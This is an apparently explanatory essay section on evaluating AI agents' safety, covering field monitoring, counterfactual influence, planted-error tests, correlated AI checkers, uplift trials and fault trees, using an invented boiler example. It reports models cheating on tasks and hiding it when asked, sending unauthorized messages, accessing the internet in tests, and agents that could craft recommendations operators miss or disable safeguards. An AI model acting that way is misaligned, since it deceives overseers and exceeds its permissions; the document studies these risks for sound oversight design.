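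Monitoring mostly finds what people set it up to look for. After incidents in its own hacking tests, Anthropic filtered its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about models reaching the internet by mistake but offers little reassurance about an agent that misreports its work without going online.

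Asking the agent doesn't fill this gap, because its answers may not be reliable. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal as cheating, and it found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 12.6%. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. A monitor therefore needs records from the systems the agent acts on, such as the gas valve's log, and the agent must not be able to edit them.

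A good field record also goes out of date. When an agent does well, people tend to give it harder tasks and check it less, as Anthropic's data on auto-approval suggest, so the record no longer describes the situations the agent works in. And for a catastrophic mishap, field data come only after somebody has died. Field monitoring is much better suited to frequent, reversible mistakes, where a company can collect thousands of results at little cost.

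### Whether good behaviour should lower a grade

Some people conclude from these problems that propensity should never lower a grade. A behavior may be much more or less common in tests than in use, the model may have detected the test, and one sentence in the instructions can change the result by a factor of 30. Retraining also makes an old record outdated.

The objection to ignoring propensity is that a reliable agent and an unreliable one would get the same grade. In the workplace tests with the confirmation policy, Sol sent unauthorized messages six times as often as Astra (8.4% against 1.4%). A company that looked only at what the agents can do and access would give both the same freedom to send email. Developers would also have little reason to make a better-behaved agent, since customers would have to do as much checking either way.

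The "raise only" rule answers much of this objection, because bad test results make the unreliable agent's grade stricter while the reliable one keeps its design grade. The rule doesn't require anyone to trust a clean record. It fails to separate the two agents only when their design grade is already the strictest possible.

In that case, how an agent tends to behave can still affect what it is allowed to do. A company could let the more reliable agent do more without approval, provided its mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. Insurers similarly charge careful drivers less, although a careful driver's car still has to pass its brake test. The boiler agent could earn permission to change the room temperature without asking, because anyone who feels cold can change it back, but no record of good behaviour would justify removing the gas cut-off.

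## How to measure an agent's influence over a hazardous outcome

Bad advice does no damage if somebody catches it every time, however often an agent gives it. If nobody checks, even an agent that rarely gives bad advice can kill someone. Tests of capability and propensity don't distinguish these situations, so an engineer needs to measure the agent's counterfactual influence, which is how much the probability of a hazardous outcome changes when the agent's action changes and everything else stays the same.

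### The formula

If H is the hazardous outcome and A is the agent's action, the influence is

I = P(H | do(A = hazardous)) − P(H | do(A = safe))

An influence of 1 means that the action alone decides whether the outcome happens, and 0 means that it makes no difference.

The "do" means the evaluator sets the action herself instead of waiting to see what the agent chooses. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this kind of intervention as forcing a variable to take a value regardless of what normally determines it. Without it, an agent's logs can be very misleading. Suppose the boiler agent recommends closing the gas valve mainly when the pressure is already dangerous. Accidents will then follow its safe advice more often than its risky advice, and someone reading the logs might conclude that risky advice protects people. If the evaluator picks the advice by tossing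 a coin, the pressure will be about the same for both kinds of advice, so any large difference in accidents should come from the advice.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Suppose an agent advises the operator of a boiler that has no independent gas cut-off. A technician has made the agent's login read-only, so it can now affect the valve only by persuading the operator. To measure its influence, an evaluator writes 200 hazardous recommendations, mixes them with ordinary ones in a simulator, and counts how many of the hazardous ones operators follow.

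In this invented example, operators in a quiet control room follow 14 of 200 hazardous recommendations. In a busy room, where alarms are sounding and recommendations arrive every few seconds, they follow 140 of 200. Assume that the valve opens at the wrong moment whenever an operator follows a hazardous recommendation, and never after a safe one. The agent's influence is then 0.07 in the quiet room (95% interval about 0.04 to 0.11) and 0.70 in the busy one (about 0.63 to 0.76). Its design grade is the same in both rooms because the documents call it "advisory" in both.

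An AI tool that only gives advice can have a large influence on people's decisions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Measured by that drop, the tool's influence on ratings was about 0.60 for the first group and 0.37 for the second. But the product was simulated, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The experiment also measured only ratings, and several more things would have to happen before a wrong rating injured a patient.

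In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people programming with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and left 43, so the agent's influence on the finished code was about 0.61 (43/71).

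The participants' confidence ratings would not have revealed this. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked and the time they took were better guides. On tasks where they fixed the defect, they rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average and took 10.8 minutes, compared with 3.49 and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who has just seen the agent fail is much more alert than one who has seen it do well for months.

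A test also has to cover the relevant kind of review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review. Better displays may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find a computer-use agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

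The tenfold difference between the two control rooms is only an illustration. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, time pressure did not make the pathologists follow wrong AI advice more often, although it seemed to worsen the consequences for their accuracy. An evaluator should therefore test with and without time pressure instead of assuming that pressure multiplies mistakes by a standard factor.

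### From influence to risk

Influence says what happens if the agent acts hazardously, and propensity says how often it does. For a single recommendation, the agent's contribution to risk is

contribution = propensity × influence

If the adviser makes a hazardous recommendation once in 1,000 times, its contribution is 0.00007 in the quiet room and 0.0007 in the busy one.

The number of recommendations matters too, partly because it determines how long a reviewer can spend on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. An operator with six hours a day can spend three minutes on each of 120 recommendations, but only one minute on each of 360. Suppose this difference turns the quiet room into the busy one. The expected number of wrong valve openings then rises from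 0.0084 a day (120 × 0.001 × 0.07) to 0.252 (360 × 0.001 × 0.70), or from about one every four months to one every four days. Tripling the agent's output has increased the expected number of wrong openings thirtyfold, without any change in the agent's propensity.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the control room is busy 10% of the time, so the average influence is 0.133, but the agent makes all its hazardous recommendations during busy periods, because unusual sensor readings confuse both it and the operator. Multiplying the averages gives a contribution of 0.000133, but the correct figure is 0.0007, over five times higher. The evaluator should multiply propensity by influence for each situation, then average the results.

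### Mistakes that reviewers miss

An average over planted errors can hide a kind of error that reviewers rarely catch. Suppose the 200 hazardous recommendations were of four kinds, 50 of each, and the unhurried operators followed 1, 1, 2 and 10 of them. The influence is 0.07 overall but 0.20 for the last kind. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 75% on one programming task to 8% on another, so the influence ranged from about 0.25 to 0.92.

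An agent that makes mistakes at random will have roughly the average influence. An agent that can predict what the operator will overlook, and is trying to get a bad recommendation accepted, can choose the kind with the highest influence. If A(c) is the set of hazardous actions available to an agent with capability c, then

worst-case influence = the largest I(a) for any action a in A(c)

A more capable agent has more actions to choose from, so this maximum can rise with capability but never fall. For example, the agent might write a recommendation that looks safe on every gauge the operator normally checks. It can do this without intending harm, since an agent trained to produce whatever reviewers approve may learn to make mistakes they don't notice.

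Influence therefore depends on the agent as well as on the operator and the boiler. An evaluator can estimate the worst case by asking people and a capable model to search for hazardous recommendations that operators accept, then testing the most successful kinds on new operators. She should repeat the search for each more capable agent, because operators may spot the old planted errors much more easily than the new agent's errors.

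### Choosing a baseline

The formula compares a hazardous action with a safe one by the same agent. But a company deciding whether to install the agent wants to know whether the boiler will be safer with the agent than with whatever it would replace.

Suppose operators open the valve at the wrong moment 70 times in 100,000 decisions with the agent in the busy room, and 7 times in the quiet one. These figures and the others are invented.

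| What the company would use instead | Wrong openings per 100,000 decisions | Change with the agent, busy room | Change with the agent, quiet room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 30 | +40 | −23 |
| A human expert | 10 | +60 | −3 |
| An older control system | 90 | −20 | −83 |

In the busy room, the agent does better than the old system but much worse than a human expert. A developer could therefore make it look safe by comparing it only with the old system.

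Comparing each model only with the one before it has a similar problem. If five models in a row each make a dangerous task 1.2 times as likely to succeed, each step looks small, but the five together make success about 2.5 times as likely. A fixed baseline avoids this, although it becomes less realistic as people get used to having the older models.

For the assurance grade, it seems best to compare hazardous and safe actions by the same agent, because the grade is meant to reflect how much control the agent has. A new boiler system needs just as much checking even if the old one was dangerous. When deciding whether to install the new system, the company should compare it with the best alternative it could realistically have.

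### An uplift trial in a biology laboratory

Researchers can use an uplift trial to measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. They give a random half of the participants access to the model and compare the two groups' results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, which ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

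The participants worked on tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76. They mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, but there were too few successes to estimate it precisely. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without.

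The researchers later combined the results from all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through most of the steps. These results are a reason to suspect a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, and the interval is also consistent with no effect or a lower chance of success.

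The trial measures the effect of giving these models to novices who already have internet access. It doesn't measure how often people would attempt something dangerous, which is also needed to calculate the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. They caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. An agent that operates laboratory equipment would need a separate trial, because it could replace some of the manual skills that the novices lacked.

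The trial is also hard to repeat for every new model. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or over 22,000 hours across all participants. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group, twenty times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 9.4% (1.42 times as many successes).

### When either of two causes is enough

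Suppose two agents control the boiler and both send a command to open the valve at the wrong moment. Either command alone is enough to open it. If the evaluator makes one agent act safely, the other still opens the valve, so the formula gives each agent an influence of 1 − 1 = 0, even though they caused the explosion together.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual causation handles such cases. As Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain it, an action is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

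- The action and the outcome both happened.
- There is some change to the other circumstances that would make the outcome depend on the action. The outcome must still happen under that change if the action stays as it was, even if any of the steps leading from the action to the outcome are put back to what they actually were.
- The proposed cause contains nothing unnecessary.

In the boiler example, the change is that the second agent sends no command. The valve would then open only if the first agent told it to, so the first agent's command is a cause. The second agent's command is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

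The part of the second condition about intermediate steps matters when one event produces the outcome before another can. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. Only Suzy's throw is a cause, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Similarly, if one agent's command opened the valve and another agent's command arrived a second later, only the first command would be a cause.

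Chockler and Halpern then define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote by 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. For the two boiler agents, N is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

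This measure is useful for investigating an accident, since it prevents each agent's developer from escaping responsibility by pointing to the other, but it is much less useful for calculating risk. The eleven responsibilities in the unanimous vote add up to 11/6, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the measure doesn't behave like a probability. In one of its examples, a voter with eight votes and a voter with three both back the winner. The second voter has a responsibility of 1/2, although the first could have decided the result alone. Multiplying an agent's responsibility by its propensity would therefore not give the chance of an accident.

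Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also accounts for uncertainty, by averaging responsibility over the situations that someone thought possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This still measures a share of blame, not how likely the prisoner was to die.

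Changing both agents' actions together is better for grading. The valve opens if both act hazardously and stays shut if both act safely, so their joint influence is 1. Evaluators should use this method whenever several agents run on the same model, because one unusual sensor reading could make them all fail at once.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A company might add a second AI model to check the boiler agent's recommendations, and a third to check those that get through. If each checker misses 10% of hazardous recommendations and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss one is

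p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the chance that one checker misses it. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, the chance is about 6%, so the agent has six times as much influence as the company would expect from independent checkers.

The correlation of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better, and compared their choices with trusted answers. The models were right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The models came from three companies, so buying checkers from different suppliers may not help much.

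Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation, ρ, into an effective number of judges by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the correction statisticians apply to related test runs. By this measure, the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, built from five weaker models with two prompts each, had a correlation of about 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

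Other studies had similar findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among those with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as their capabilities improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the problem persisted even when one of the judges was a different kind of model.

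When the same model is both agent and checker, it may also judge its own actions too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own than when they see it in a new conversation. Running the check in a new conversation should reduce this bias, but the checker may still share the agent's blind spots.

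Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models provided as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8. However, a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Adding weaker models is useful only if they catch enough mistakes to make up for the ones they introduce.

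These experiments tested judgments of text, so the correlation could be different for the boiler checkers. An evaluator can measure it by giving every checker the same planted errors and counting how many errors get past all of them. That count gives the influence directly, without any assumption about whether the checkers are independent.

### Counterfactual harm

An agent can reduce the total number of accidents while causing some that would not otherwise have happened. Counterfactual influence adds these effects together, but Richens and colleagues' measure, counterfactual harm, separates them by counting only how much worse off people are than they would have been under a default action, leaving out anyone who is not worse off.

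They illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 20% of patients die, which is 30 percentage points fewer than with no treatment.

| Treatment | Would have died, but lives | Would have lived, but dies | Change in the chance of death |
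|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The second treatment has a counterfactual harm of 0.1 because half of the patients it kills would have survived without it. Many people would prefer the first treatment for that reason, and someone installing a boiler agent might care about the same distinction.

Harm is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a randomized trial gives the results for each group but doesn't show how each patient would have fared in the other group. If 20% die with treatment and 50% without, everyone who died with treatment might have died anyway, or they might all have lived. The share of patients harmed could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and the trial can't show where in that range it falls. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives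 on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) notes that experimental data alone give an exact figure only if everyone, or no one, dies in one of the groups.

An evaluator can partly solve this problem for an agent by running the same simulated day twice, with the same weather, faults and operator responses, and changing only the agent's action. The result is only as accurate as the simulation, and human operators are especially hard to simulate.

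Ranking agents by counterfactual harm can also lead to contradictions. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an invented example with tuberculosis patients in *Counterfactual Harm*. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds are better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. If the options were three boiler agents, a company that always switched to the one that did better head-to-head could keep cycling through all three. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes instead, because a trial can measure them and they always give a consistent ranking.

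*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm in terms of actual causation and a default level of well-being. Its use of actual causation connects it to the earlier problem of two sufficient causes. Someone still has to choose the default, and deciding whether harm occurred can take an impractical amount of computation unless the model has few variables.

Counterfactual influence is therefore the better basis for a grade. A company should still consider counterfactual harm before installing an agent, particularly if the agent would endanger people who are safe now, such as those living next to a boiler that already has a reliable cut-off.

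### Fault trees

Engineers already use fault trees to calculate something very similar to counterfactual influence. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident, called the top event, back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) gives a component's Birnbaum index, a common measure of its importance, as the probability of the top event if the component has failed minus the probability if it has not. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) defines the same measure for systems in which components fail independently. In such systems, seeing that one component has failed gives no information about the others, so the probability of the top event is the same whether the failure is observed or deliberately caused.

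*Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) uses fault trees to check the control categories in the military standard. Smith assumes that the software always fails, then calculates how likely the accident is with only the other protections left.

| Probability of the accident if the software always fails | Likely control category |
|---|---|
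| 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 up to 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in a trillion up to 1 in 100 million | 3 |

In his example of a hypothetical launch system, the probability of an accidental launch was about one in a million, which suggests category 2. The method is attractive because nobody has to estimate how often the software fails. But the ranges are only rough guides, since two of his diagrams, one for category 2 and one for category 3, have two hardware safeguards each and give the same probability.

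The result also depends on the numbers for the other protections. Smith assumes that operators fail once in 1,000 times and hardware once in 10,000. If an operator is the only protection against the boiler adviser, the probability that this protection fails is 0.001 by Smith's figure. The planted-error test gave 0.07 in the quiet room and 0.70 in the busy one, which are 70 and 700 times as high. A fault tree that uses Smith's figure could support a much more lenient grade than the operators' behaviour justifies.

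Assuming that the software always fails can still be too optimistic for a learned agent. Two independent gas detectors that each fail once in 10,000 times will both fail once in 100 million. But if the agent has a 1% chance of disabling both through their network, the probability of an accident is at least 1 in 100, a million times higher. The engineer has to estimate how likely each protection is to fail when the agent is acting against it. Smith's analysis leaves out software interlocks, such as firewalls, which are the kind of protection a capable agent is most likely to defeat.

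### Measures that could set a grade today

| Measure | What it requires | Use for a grade today |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Realistic errors and the reviewers who will do the job | Good for human and AI reviewers |
| Fault tree | A list of protections and a failure rate for each | Good if engineers measure the rates that matter most |
| Uplift trial | Months of work with many participants | Occasional, for models that could help people cause severe harm |
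| Degree of responsibility | A causal model of the accident | Poor, but useful in an investigation |
| Counterfactual harm | A causal model or a realistic simulator | Limited mostly to simulations |

For the boiler adviser, the evaluator should combine a planted-error test with a fault tree. The test estimates how often the operator fails to catch an error, and the fault tree shows what else could prevent the accident. Before starting, she should set the highest failure rate at which the operator still counts as protection. She should compare that limit with the upper end of the failure rate's uncertainty interval, measured for the kind of error operators miss most often and under the heaviest workload they are likely to face.

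Any reasonable limit would rule out the operators in the busy room. There is no gas cut-off, so without them the agent effectively controls the valve. An engineer would then move the agent from category 4 to category 1, changing its index from 3 to 1.

The time a test takes depends partly on how rare the planted errors are. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching X-ray images miss more targets when only 2% of images contain one than when half do. A test in which errors are common would therefore overstate how well the boiler operators catch them. If 2% of the recommendations contain planted errors, a test with 200 errors needs 10,000 recommendations, which would take about 170 hours at a minute each. If half contain errors, the test would take less than seven hours, but the result would be much less reliable.

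Airports save time by testing screeners during their normal work. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes, many add pictures of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of real luggage to measure how well screeners perform and give them feedback. A boiler company could similarly plant wrong recommendations in an operator's ordinary work, provided that the system blocks any command that results from one. Each would then take only a minute or so of extra work.

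AI reviewers are cheaper to test, but their performance also depends on how much checking they can do. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers caught none of the planted errors when they could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each setting had only 25 faulty drafts, so the percentages are rough. But a company that tests its reviewer with nine lookups and then allows only one to save money could miss about two-thirds of the errors it expects to catch.

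Planted errors can't show that a reviewer is extremely reliable, for the same reason that clean test runs can't show that software almost never fails. To support Smith's assumed rate of one failure in 1,000, the reviewer would have to catch about 3,000 planted errors without a miss. If 2% of recommendations are errors, that means reviewing 150,000 recommendations. For a hazard that could kill someone, installing and testing a gas cut-off would probably be cheaper.
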